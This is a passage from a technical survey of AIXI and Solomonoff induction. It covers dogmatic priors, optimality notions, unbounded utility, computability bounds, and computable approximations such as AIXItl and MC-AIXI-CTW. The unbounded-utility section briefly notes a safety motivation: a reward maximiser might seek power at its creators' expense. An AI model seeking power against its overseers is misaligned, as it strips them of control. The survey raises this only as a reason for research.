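5. Deviating from π can therefore be worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is just under 0.01. As long as the agent expects π to bring more than 0.01, it follows π.

Such an agent can do worse than chance. Suppose it earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior also gets a third of the bits right, whereas guessing by coin toss would get half. An agent that cares only about its next reward would avoid this problem, because threats about the future don't affect it.

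Solomonoff induction has no comparable weakness, because a predictor receives the next bit regardless of its guess, so a hypothesis that keeps being wrong loses weight. AIXI never tests what the Hell hypothesis predicts about other actions. It learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but it does not in general learn to predict the rewards that other policies would have brought.

Leike and Hutter also built an "indifference prior" for agents with a finite lifetime of m steps and two actions, 0 and 1. Each program on their modified machine starts with m extra bits, one per step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine passes the environment the action the agent didn't choose. All 2^m patterns of bits have equal weight, so whatever the agent does, the environment receives every sequence of actions with the same probability. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward,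 so every policy is optimal.

An agent with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum when measured with another prior. Conversely, for any AIXI agent, we can choose a measure that gives it a low score. Suppose AIXI's first action is "left", and the measure gives nearly all its weight to an environment where starting with "left" brings a reward of 0 forever and starting with anything else brings 1 forever. AIXI then scores almost 0, while any policy that starts differently scores almost 1. For some universal priors, a policy of doing nothing scores within ε of the maximum. AIXI is therefore the upper limit that *From AGI to ASI* describes only if the agent and the measure use the same prior.

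### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property whatever universal prior it uses, so the result seemed to avoid the problem of choosing a prior. His *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves a similar result for prediction, that the universal mixture is Pareto optimal on most of the performance measures the paper considers.

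For agents, however, Pareto optimality turned out to be no help in telling good policies from bad ones. Leike and Hutter proved that in the class of all computable environments, *every* policy is Pareto optimal, so an agent that does nothing meets the criterion just as AIXI does. Suppose policy B does better than policy A in some environment. Then after some history they take different actions. Consider an environment that first reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes A's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. A does better than B there, so B does not Pareto-dominate A. This environment is computable even if A is not, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action.

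### Asymptotic optimality

Another way to avoid depending on the prior is to judge an agent by its long-run performance. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, distinguish two kinds of asymptotic optimality. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in a class, the gap between its expected future reward and the best possible one shrinks to zero. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time shrinks to zero, which allows infinitely many mistakes as long as they become rare.

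Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. His result is broader than the one about dogmatic priors because it covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over computable environments, however sensible the prior.

Sunehag and Hutter (2012) note in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* that a Bayesian agent can fail even when there are only finitely many deterministic environments and it gives each a positive probability. The two levers are an example. If the right lever gives a reward of 1 but the agent initially gives this a probability of 5%, it will forever get half the reward it could.

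Lattimore and Hutter then proved that no policy at all is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment, if the discount function is computable. With a discount factor of 0.9, the argument goes as follows:

1. Imagine an environment in which "up" always pays 0.5 and "down" always pays 0. Three downs in a row would cost the agent 27% of its expected future reward. A strongly optimal policy must therefore stop playing three downs in a row after some time T.
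2. Change the environment so that, after time T, the third consecutive down pays 1 and so does every further down that follows it.
3. The policy never plays three downs in a row after T, so it receives the same percepts as before and never discovers the change. Its future is worth at most 0.5, while always playing down would be worth 0.81.

Whether a weakly optimal policy exists depends on the discount function. With geometric discounting, one exists, but no such policy is computable. For any computable policy, a diagonal argument constructs an environment that gives a reward of 1 exactly when the agent does something the policy would not do. If step k instead has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. In this case no weakly optimal policy exists, computable or not, because the agent would have to explore for longer and longer periods, which would take up too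 much of its life.

Leike and Hutter's 2015 survey of optimality notions lists strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but the proof applies only to deterministic policies. A randomized agent could play down at step t with probability 1/∛t. This probability shrinks to zero, so the expected loss from exploring does too, but the probability shrinks slowly enough that three downs in a row will keep occurring. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called Inq that achieves strong asymptotic optimality with probability 1 in all computable probabilistic environments, provided that it looks only a bounded distance ahead. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in.

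Other remedies also add exploration. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) proved a form of asymptotic optimality for Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. The optimistic agents of Sunehag and Hutter act on whichever remaining hypothesis predicts the most reward. In the lever example, an optimistic agent tries the right lever at once and goes back to the left if it gets no reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends adding exploration to AIXI.

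*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that directly predicts the total reward following each action, without predicting individual percepts. With a fixed probability it picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest predicted reward. AIQI satisfies a relaxed form of strong asymptotic optimality that allows a gap of up to ε. Some gap is expected because an agent that never stops making random moves keeps losing some reward.

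It is doubtful whether a good agent should be asymptotically optimal. Suppose pressing a certain button ends all future reward. Once the agent has pressed it, every policy is worth 0, so anything the agent does is optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this flaw in their definitions but think it is unavoidable in environments with irreversible mistakes. An agent that has to try everything will eventually press the button. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, a weakly optimal agent designed by Tor Lattimore, must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. AIXI may therefore fail to be asymptotically optimal because its beliefs justify caution.

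### Unbounded utility

All these results assume that rewards are bounded. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, examined what happens if they are not. Suppose the agent's percepts include the balance of a bank account, which can be any whole number, and its utility is the balance it will see after its next action. The agent cannot then use expected utility to choose between policies:

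1. Number all programs that might output a whole number, and let B(n) be the largest output among the first n that halt. Like the Busy Beaver function, B outgrows every computable function: whichever one we choose, B(n) exceeds it for infinitely many n.
2. For each n, there is an environment that fits everything the agent has seen so far and then shows it a balance of at least B(n), whatever it does. Its program only needs to contain the program that outputs B(n) and some fixed extra code.
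3. The environment's prior probability is therefore at least 1/f(n), where f is a computable function.
4. B(n) exceeds f(n) infinitely often, so infinitely many environments each add at least 1 to the expected utility. The sum has no finite value.

The expected utility of every policy is undefined if utility is unbounded in both directions, and infinite or undefined if utility is unbounded only from above. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already concluded, in a simpler setting, that expected utilities for a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

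de Blanc lists several ways out. The agent could consider fewer environments, or its utility could depend on something other than its percepts. An uncomputable utility function can also work. For example, if the utility of a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, it is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility. The simplest solution is to bound the utility function, as AIXI does by keeping rewards between 0 and 1.

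Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI from sums of rewards to any continuous utility function, which roughly means one that a long enough part of the history determines almost completely, and prove that a best policy exists. Every such function is bounded because their agents have finitely many actions and percepts, so de Blanc's result does not apply. They are partly motivated by safety, since a reward maximiser might seek power at its creators' expense no matter what rewards they gave it.

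### The search for a natural prior

Someone could defend AIXI by arguing that the bad priors are artificial and that a reasonable universal machine would not produce them. The indifference prior, for instance, requires a machine with no programs of m bits or fewer, where m is the agent's lifetime. A precise account of "reasonable" would then partly restore the case that AIXI is optimal.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, derive Solomonoff induction from four principles of rational behaviour, then extend the argument to AIXI. A predictor must use a program to make its predictions, choose consistently between bets, base its initial preference between programs only on their length and on what is at stake, and keep its choice when new data agree with what it predicted. But the third principle refers to programs for a particular machine.

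Being indifferent between codes of equal length doesn't determine which code to use. In their own example, a box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the code first separates fruit from vegetables and then apples from oranges, treating each choice as even gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and the apple and the orange 1/4 each. If the code has one symbol for each object, all three have a probability of 1/3.

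In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by comparing all of them. His method resembles a random walk that moves from each machine to another it can simulate, and is more likely to move to one that takes only a short program to simulate. If the walk had settled into a stable distribution, the machines visited most often would have been good candidates. Leike and Hutter report that no stable distribution exists.

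We might instead accept any machine that can simulate, and be simulated by, some standard machine using only short programs. This condition doesn't exclude dogmatic priors. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. To run the dogmatic machine's programs, the standard machine needs roughly as many extra bits as it takes to describe the standard machine, the policy π and ε, which is not many if π is "do nothing". We would also still have to choose the standard machine.

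A different kind of restriction does rule out one of the strangest results. Legg and Joel Veness suggested a symmetric prior, under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. One way to construct such a prior is to pair every environment with an equally weighted twin that turns each reward r into 1 − r. Any policy that ignores its percepts then also scores 1/2, leaving aside environments that stop producing percepts. Doing nothing can therefore come close to the top score only if no policy scores much above 1/2. However, symmetry does not determine how much weight each pair should get.

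We can also restrict the environments instead of the prior. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if it can fully observe the state of its environment, can always get from any state to any other, and looks further ahead as time goes on. In such environments no mistake is permanent, and a sufficiently patient agent always has a reason to explore. AIXI's class of environments must include ones with traps, because these are computable too. For that class, Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, whose results depend on the choice of universal machine.

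## How far beyond computation the ideal agents lie

No program computes Solomonoff's predictions or AIXI's actions, but if they are limit computable, some program's guesses eventually settle on them. No program can do this for anything higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives bounds on where the ideals lie in this hierarchy. In the table, an upper bound is a level that certainly contains the ideal, and a lower bound is a degree of difficulty that it certainly has. An asterisk marks lower bounds proved only for some universal machines.

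| Ideal | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior, M(x) | Semicomputable (Σ₁) | Not computable |
| Its predictions, M(x1)/M(x) | Limit computable (Δ₂) | Not semicomputable |
| Predictions that leave out programs that fall silent | Δ₃ | Not limit computable* |
| Epsilon-optimal AIXI | Limit computable (Δ₂) | As hard as the halting problem* |
| Exact AIXI | Δ₃ | Not computable; as hard as the halting problem* |
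| Epsilon-optimal AIXI, counting only endless histories | Δ₃ | Not limit computable* |
| Exact AIXI, counting only endless histories | Δ₄ | Not limit computable* |

A program needs a halting oracle for its guesses to settle on a Δ₃ answer, and a stronger oracle for Δ₄. The results for AIXI apply to agents that act forever. Leike and Hutter noted in 2015 that an agent with a fixed lifetime faces only finitely many histories, so some program can store all of exact AIXI's actions in a finite table.

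### Why the predictions are harder than the prior

A program's estimate of M(x) can only rise as it finds more programs that print x. A prediction is the ratio of two such estimates and can rise or fall. Suppose the programs found so far that print x have a total weight of 8/32, and those that go on to print a 1 have 4/32. The estimated probability of a 1 is 50%. If another program with a weight of 8/32 is then found to print x followed by a 0, the estimate drops to 25%, and programs found later may raise it again.

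A cleverer method might conceivably approach the predictions from below. Sterkenburg gives a simple proof that none does:

1. Suppose that a program can approach each predicted probability from below. Use it to look for a run of 1s after which the predictor gives another 1 a probability above one half. The search examines runs of every length in parallel.
2. The search succeeds, because the sequence 1111... is computable and Solomonoff's predictor converges on it. Once a lower estimate passes one half, the true probability must be above one half too.
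3. Write down that run of 1s, and then a 0.
4. Search again for a run of 1s that, added to what is already written, makes the predictor expect another 1. This search also succeeds, since a sequence that continues with 1s forever is still computable. Write a 0 after that run, and repeat.

The result is a computable sequence of 1s in which 0s keep appearing, and the predictor gives each of those 0s a probability below one half. Its predictions therefore do not converge on this sequence, although Solomonoff's predictor converges on every computable one. The proof fails if the estimates can fall as well as rise, because an estimate above one half would then not guarantee that the probability itself is above one half.

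Leike and Hutter were the first to prove this, in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). In 2017 they adopted a version of Sterkenburg's argument, which is simpler than their original one.

Prediction becomes even harder if the mixture leaves out programs that eventually stop printing. Whether a program prints forever is a question at level Π₂, like Turing's circle-free problem. Leike and Hutter built a universal machine on which this mixture would give the answers to such questions. Nearly all of the machine's programs come in pairs of equal length, one printing the exact inverse of the other (1s for 0s and 0s for 1s). These pairs give a string and its inverse equal probabilities. The machine also has one unpaired program for each number n, which prints a string specific to n and continues forever only if the answer to the nth question is yes. If it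 stops printing, the mixture leaves it out. Comparing the probabilities of the string and its inverse therefore answers the question, so the mixture cannot be limit computable. Solomonoff's ordinary predictions, by contrast, remain limit computable when rescaled to add up to 1.

### No level has its own universal predictor

Sterkenburg uses the proof with the 0s to test a different idea of universality, that one method might do about as well as any *possible* method, even if no method can be guaranteed to succeed on every sequence. For this to make sense, the method must itself be possible. Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor does about as well as every other computable predictor.

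The semicomputable priors do include one, M, that dominates all the others. For any other semicomputable prior, there is a fixed fraction such that M gives every string at least that fraction of the probability the other prior gives it. As Sterkenburg explains, the first diagonal argument fails here for the same reason it fails for programs that may run forever. Adding one to a program's answer leads to a contradiction only if the program answers. Allowing priors to lose probability avoids the contradiction in the same way.

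However, a predictor has to output conditional probabilities, and M's conditional probabilities are not semicomputable. The larger class of all limit-computable predictors includes Solomonoff's, but no predictor in that class does about as well as all the others. Given any limit-computable predictor, we can use a halting oracle to run Putnam's construction on it. This produces a limit-computable sequence that the predictor keeps failing to predict, while some other limit-computable predictor gets every bit right. Sterkenburg points out that the same two arguments work at every higher level, given suitable oracles, so no level of the hierarchy contains a predictor that is universal for that level.

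### Planning and exact ties

An agent has to choose actions as well as predict. Choosing them can be undecidable even if the agent knows exactly how its environment works. Leike and Hutter cite a 1999 paper by Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon for one such case, in which the agent only partly observes the environment's state and plans with no limit on the number of steps. The agent has to act on a belief, which is a list of probabilities for the possible states. Even a few states allow infinitely many beliefs, so a planner cannot work through them all.

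Choosing the exact best action can be uncomputable even in much simpler settings. Suppose an agent reads the text of a program p and then pulls one of two levers once. Lever A gives a reward of 1 with probability exactly one half. Lever B gives the same reward with a probability that depends on p. If p halts after s steps, the probability is one half plus 1/2^(s+1) when s is even, and one half minus 1/2^(s+1) when s is odd. If p never halts, it is exactly one half.

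We can calculate B's probability as precisely as we like. Running p for 20 steps either reveals s or fixes the probability to within one in a million. Yet no program Q always picks a best lever:

1. Write a program p that runs Q on p's own text to find out which lever Q would pull.
2. If Q would pull A, let p halt after an even number of steps, which makes B better.
3. If Q would pull B, let p halt after an odd number of steps, which makes A better.

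If the levers are equally good, either choice is fine, but Q can never establish that they are equal, so it can't determine when it may stop calculating. An agent that accepts a loss of one in a million can stop after 20 steps.

Leike and Hutter prove that for any known, computable environment that never stops producing percepts, the exact best policy is limit computable. An epsilon-optimal policy is computable if the discount function is, because a planner can ignore rewards so distant that they carry almost no weight. These results cover partially observed problems with discounting, so an agent can plan well in them even where exact questions about the best plan are undecidable.

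AIXI's environment is unknown, and the values of its actions are only limit computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to them. If two actions have different values, the estimates eventually rank the better one higher permanently. If the values are equal, the ranking may keep changing forever, and the program's choice with it. Recognising ties therefore requires one more level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which is why Leike and Hutter's upper bound for exact AIXI is Δ₃.

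### Counting only histories that never end

The second cause is a detail of AIXI's definition. The expectimax formula for a lifetime of m steps adds up all the rewards in a history and multiplies the sum by the probability of the *complete* history up to step m. A history that ends before step m contributes nothing, even if it has already brought rewards. Hutter originally defined AIXI for an infinite lifetime by letting m grow without limit in this formula. Leike and Hutter call the result the iterative value and note that it conditions on surviving forever.

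They give an example in which choosing actions by iterative value goes wrong. One action gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The other gives a reward of, say, 0.01, and then the environment continues forever without further rewards. The iterative value of the first action is zero, so the agent takes the second and gets a hundredth of the reward it could have had.

The recursive value fixes this by multiplying each reward by the probability of the history up to the moment the reward arrives. Wyeth and Hutter's risky action has a 50% chance each time of ending the flow of percepts. Always taking it has a recursive value of 2/3 but an iterative value of zero, because the chance that the percepts continue forever is zero.

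The iterative value is also harder to compute than the recursive value. For the recursive value, looking further ahead can only add rewards, so a program can approach the total from below. For the iterative value, looking further ahead may also show that a promising history ends, which cancels rewards already counted. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.5 forever, and another gives a reward of 1 at step t if a certain machine prints at least t digits, and otherwise ends the environment. The iterative value of the second action is 1 if the machine prints forever and 0 if it doesn't. To choose correctly between them, an agent must determine whether the machine prints forever, which is the circle-free problem. Allowing the agent a small loss doesn't make this easier, because the values of the two actions differ by 0.5 in either case.

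Leike and Hutter leave open whether an environment can really end. They refer to work by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter, who interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of death. Sterkenburg, who regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device for obtaining a universal prior, objects to reading it as something like the end of the universe. He argues that the theory claims generality because we can supposedly encode any learning problem as a sequence of bits, so we should be able to encode the end of the universe too. But an "end" symbol would not remove the missing probability, because a program stuck in an endless calculation would never print the symbol. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the missing probability represents ignorance, which avoids Sterkenburg's objection because nothing has to end.

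### A limit-computable version of AIXI

With the recursive value and a small tolerance for error, both causes disappear. A program can then settle on an action for any history as follows:

1. It keeps an estimate of the recursive value of each action and improves all the estimates in parallel. They converge, though they may rise and fall on the way.
2. It sticks to its current choice unless another action's estimate is better by more than a margin δ.
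3. Once the estimates are accurate enough, every switch raises the true value by at least δ/2. Since values lie between 0 and 1, the program switches only finitely many times, and the action it ends up with is within δ of the best.

Losses from successive choices can add up, so the margin should shrink with each action. If it is ε/2 for the first action, ε/4 for the second, and so on, the total loss stays within ε. Leike and Hutter use a slightly different procedure with the same margin at every step, which limits the loss from each choice but not the total. Shrinking the margins fixes this gap in their proof.

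This agent still depends on its prior, as AIXI does. Leike and Hutter therefore adapted Lattimore's BayesExp, which explores whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount about its environment, and otherwise acts like AIXI. They replaced both the exploration and the AIXI-like behavior with nearly optimal versions. The resulting agent is limit-computable and, for discount functions such as the geometric one, weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

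### Where the bounds do not meet

For some universal machines, epsilon-optimal AIXI is no easier than limit computable, because its actions solve the halting problem. Leike and Hutter construct a prior that gives 80% of its weight to a special environment and 20% to an ordinary universal mixture. The two behave identically until the agent has observed n ones followed by a zero. After that, the special environment gives a reward of 0.5 forever if the agent chooses α. If the agent chooses β, the environment gives a reward of 1 forever if the nth program halts, and otherwise produces no further output.

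If the program halts, action β is worth at least 0.8 and action α at most 0.6. If it doesn't, β is worth at most 0.2 and α at least 0.4. An agent that is always within 1/9 of the best value must therefore pick β if the program halts and α if it doesn't, so we can determine from its choice whether the program halts.

Exact AIXI is uncomputable whichever universal machine defines it. Suppose a program computed its actions. An environment could run that program, give a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program would do, and give a reward of 1 forever once the agent does anything else. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive weight, say one in a million. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, which here are all 0, so its expected future reward eventually falls below one in a million. But the expected reward for deviating would be at least one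 in a million, because the environment is consistent with the data and so its weight has not fallen. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

These lower bounds and the upper bound of Δ₃ leave open whether exact AIXI is limit computable. The abstract of the 2017 version says that it is not, but the theorems establish this only for the iterative value, on some machines, and not for the recursive value that the paper recommends. They do include an environment in which an optimal agent has to solve Π₂ problems if it always prefers the action α in a tie. The action β gives a certain reward, and α is exactly as good only if a given program halts on every input, so the agent's choice reveals whether the program does. But an agent that always takes β is also optimal in that environment, so the difficulty comes from the rule for breaking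 ties. AIXI also gives weight to every other environment, and these would probably break the exact tie.

If AIXI's actions were tied after only finitely many histories, exact AIXI would be limit computable, because a program could store the right choices for those histories and follow the estimates everywhere else. Leike and Hutter leave open whether some universal mixture produces only finitely many ties and whether another produces infinitely many, though they ask this about the iterative version of AIXI.

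The 2017 version is otherwise more careful than the papers it combines. Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper on AIXI treated the iterative value as standard and introduced the recursive value near the end. Its abstract stated that the paper gives upper and corresponding lower bounds, whereas the 2017 abstract limits the lower bounds to "most cases". The 2017 version also fixes a problem that Manlio Valenti found in a proof about the iterative value.

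### Is limit computability enough?

Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal agent must be limit computable, because a theoretical ideal is useless if an ordinary computer cannot approximate it. Epsilon-optimal AIXI meets this standard with the recursive value function but not with the iterative one.

Sterkenburg replies that someone making a prediction cannot wait forever for the guesses to settle, so they need a rule for when to stop and use the current guess. If the rule is, for example, to stop after 2^n steps when predicting the bit after the first n, then the approximation and the rule together form an ordinary program, and Putnam's argument produces a computable sequence that program never learns. The same is true of any other computable rule. An uncomputable rule might preserve universality, but the person couldn't carry it out, so the ideal would still be out of reach.

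Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that different computable approximations do not always converge. Two people could therefore start from the same ideal, approximate it in different ways and never agree. This undermines a common defence of Solomonoff's prior, that the choice of universal machine matters less as data accumulate. Neth concludes that the prior's proponents must either give up this convergence or accept that the ideal is essentially uncomputable and cannot guide the inferences of humans or machines.

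Limit computability is a reasonable minimum requirement, but a weak one, because even the halting problem is limit computable. No program can calculate how long to wait for Solomonoff's predictions to reach a given accuracy, because the predictions would then be computable, and they are not.

Sterkenburg's argument refutes the claim that approximation makes a universal predictor attainable, but it does not show that every approximation predicts badly. A predictor with a time limit may do very well on sequences that are quick to generate, but showing this requires a separate proof, because the guarantee for Solomonoff induction does not carry over.

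## Computable versions of the ideal agents

A designer has to leave something out of Solomonoff induction or AIXI to make a version that a computer can run. Most proposals limit how long the candidate programs may be or how long they may run, and some replace programs with a much simpler class of models. By Putnam's argument, any such computable predictor will fail on some computable sequence. The proposals differ in which guarantees they keep and how much computation they need.

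### Levin search

Levin search, which Leonid Levin described in 1973, searches through all programs without getting stuck on one that runs forever. It works for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number. It runs all programs in parallel and checks everything they output. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2^(−l) of the computing time, so each extra bit halves its share.

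Suppose a 20-bit program finds the answer in 1,000 steps, including the check. The search gives it one step in every 1,048,576, so the search takes at most about 1.05 billion steps, or roughly a second on a machine that runs a billion steps a second. The search could take 13 days if the program had 40 bits, and about 36,500 years if it had 60.

The factor 2^l depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. If a fast factoring program exists, Levin search runs it even though nobody knows what it is, and as the numbers get larger, the search's running time grows no faster than that program's. Levin search never gives a wrong answer, because it checks each one, but it runs forever if there is no answer. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, points out that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, does not fit this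 form. An agent has no quick way to check that an action is the best one.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter's own algorithm handles problems whose answers are hard to check, and it avoids the factor 2^l. It starts from any program that solves the problem, however slowly, and divides its time between three jobs:

1. It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs. When it finds a proof that some program always gives the same output as the original and always finishes within a stated time limit, it adds that program to a list.
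2. It spends 10% working out what those time limits are for the input it has received.
3. It spends 80% running whichever listed program has the lowest time limit so far, for periods that keep doubling in length.

For any program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × (p's time limit) + d × (time to calculate that limit) + c,

where d and c don't depend on the input. If the limit is quick to calculate, the algorithm is at most about five times slower than p on large enough inputs. Hutter gives the example of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a known method takes a multiple of n^2.81. If there is a method that takes a multiple of n² log n steps, and a proof that it works, Hutter's algorithm already achieves that rate of growth.

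The drawback is the constant c, which is 40 × 2^(L+1) multiplied by a term that grows like L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. Even a proof of 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of text and far shorter than a real proof of this kind, makes c larger than 10^302. Hutter admits that the constants are "tremendous" and warns that the usual notation for running times hides them. On any input that would fit in a real computer, the slow program we started with would almost certainly finish first.

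Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, claims a bound that keeps a factor of L² but has no exponential term. In Hutter's bound, L² is the time needed to check one proof, and the exponential term comes from the number of proofs to try. If Chedid's bound held, finding a proof would take hardly longer than checking it, which is very doubtful.

Hutter's algorithm ignores programs that nobody could prove correct. This restriction is necessary because some problems have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved that for every program that solves such a problem, there is a much faster one.

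### AIXItl

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter had already used a similar idea to make AIXI computable. The resulting agent, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. Each program reads the history and outputs an action and an estimate of the reward its policy will bring.

1. Before it starts acting, AIXItl goes through all proofs up to a chosen length. It accepts a candidate only if it finds a proof that the candidate never claims more than its policy's true expected reward under AIXI's prior.
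2. In each cycle, it runs all the accepted candidates.
3. It takes the action proposed by the candidate with the highest claim.

Without the proof requirement, AIXItl could follow a useless program just because its reward estimate was enormous. But the requirement puts some good programs at a disadvantage. If the highest reward that can be proved is 0.1 for a superb chess program and 0.3 for a mediocre one, AIXItl follows the mediocre one. Hutter's description of AIXItl as superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and length holds only if we compare agents by provable reward. AIXItl also uses AIXI's prior, so a dogmatic prior could stop it from exploring too.

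After the initial search for proofs, each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. With t = 1,000 and l = 20, that is about a billion steps per action. But hardly any useful agent fits into 20 bits, and with l = 1,000 each action would take more than 10^304 steps.

### Speed priors and the Gödel machine

A speed prior gives slow programs less weight instead of setting a fixed time limit. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002. In a simple version, a program of l bits that takes t steps to print the data has weight 2^(−l)/t. A 20-bit program that takes a million steps has about the same weight as a 30-bit program that takes a thousand.

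This penalty makes the prior computable. Once we have run all programs for T steps, any that have not yet printed the data can add at most 1/T to the total, so we know how accurate our estimate is. Solomonoff's prior has no such bound, because a short program that has printed nothing for a trillion steps could still print the data later and add a large weight.

In 2016 Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Hutter proved that one speed prior predicts well whenever a program can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time, meaning time that grows as a power of the length of the data. This prior therefore has a guarantee like Solomonoff's for data that are quick to generate. However, their method of computing the prior takes doubly exponential time, and they proved that no method can compute it in polynomial time.

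Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, is a program that can rewrite any part of itself. While it works on its tasks, it searches for proofs about its own code, and it makes a change only after proving that the change will bring more expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching further. Each change is therefore an improvement, as long as the machine's axioms about its hardware and surroundings are true. But the proofs may take far too long to find, and some good changes may have no proof, so the machine might never change its original program.

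### MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; final journal version 2011) described an agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, that ran on an ordinary workstation. The agent replaces both of AIXI's components, the mixture of all programs and the expectimax calculation.

For prediction it uses context-tree weighting, which averages over models called suffix trees. A suffix tree predicts the next bit of the history from the last few bits. For example, a small tree might say that after a 0 the next bit is usually 1, but that after a 1 it depends on the bit before. If trees may look back at most five bits, there are 458,330 of them, and the number grows extremely fast with the depth. The method can still average over all of them exactly, because it calculates the probability of the data at each node of one large tree by the rule

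The value at a node with two nodes below it is the average of the estimate from the node's own counts of 0s and 1s and the product of the values at the two nodes below.

A new bit affects only the nodes that match the most recent bits, so the work per bit is proportional to the tree's depth. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) notes that the resulting prior gives large trees less weight.

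Using suffix trees of limited depth keeps the Bayesian guarantee, but only for a much smaller class of environments. The total prediction error is small if some such tree describes the environment well. No such tree can learn the sequence 1, 01, 001, 0001, and so on, even though a very short program can print it. Once the runs of zeros are longer than the tree's depth, the bits within that depth no longer show how far through a run the sequence is.

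The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search. It repeatedly simulates possible futures with its learned model, favouring actions that have done well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried, and averages the rewards. As the number of simulations grows, the averages converge on the expectimax values. In the largest test, a version of the video game Pac-Man, a full expectimax search four steps ahead could involve up to about 2 × 10^31 possible futures. The agent used only 500 simulations per action while learning.

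Veness and colleagues first let the agent learn by exploring, then measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles without exploration. The last column of the table shows the results with a simpler planner, which simulates each possible first action and then picks all later actions at random.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward | With simpler planner |
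|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
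| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Veness and colleagues describe these results as optimal or nearly so. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent also matched or beat two earlier general learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every task where they could be compared.

Careful planning made a big difference only in Extended Tiger. In this task, the agent must listen while seated to find out which of two doors hides a tiger, then stand up before opening the other door. In most of the other tasks, an accurate model was enough. Veness and colleagues suggest this is because their tasks were fairly simple.

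The Pac-Man version was much harder. It has about 10^60 possible states, and the agent saw only the nearby walls and a few clues about food and ghosts. It learned to avoid running into walls, look for food and flee from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its model used at most the last 96 bits of its history, which is less than four cycles of this game.

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes the agent as a "practical breakthrough" that answered the criticism that AIXI was only a theory. Learning all these games without being told the rules was a real achievement for one agent, but it kept little of AIXI's generality. Veness and colleagues said it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. They also had to make it explore by choosing random actions, because working out when exploration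 is worthwhile, as AIXI does, took too much computation.

### Networks trained on the output of random programs

A neural network can learn a mixture over programs without explicitly running the programs itself. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran randomly generated programs and trained networks to predict the next symbol of the output. A network that minimises its average loss on sequences from a mixture of sources makes the same predictions as the Bayesian mixture, so the ideal network for this task would make Solomonoff's predictions.

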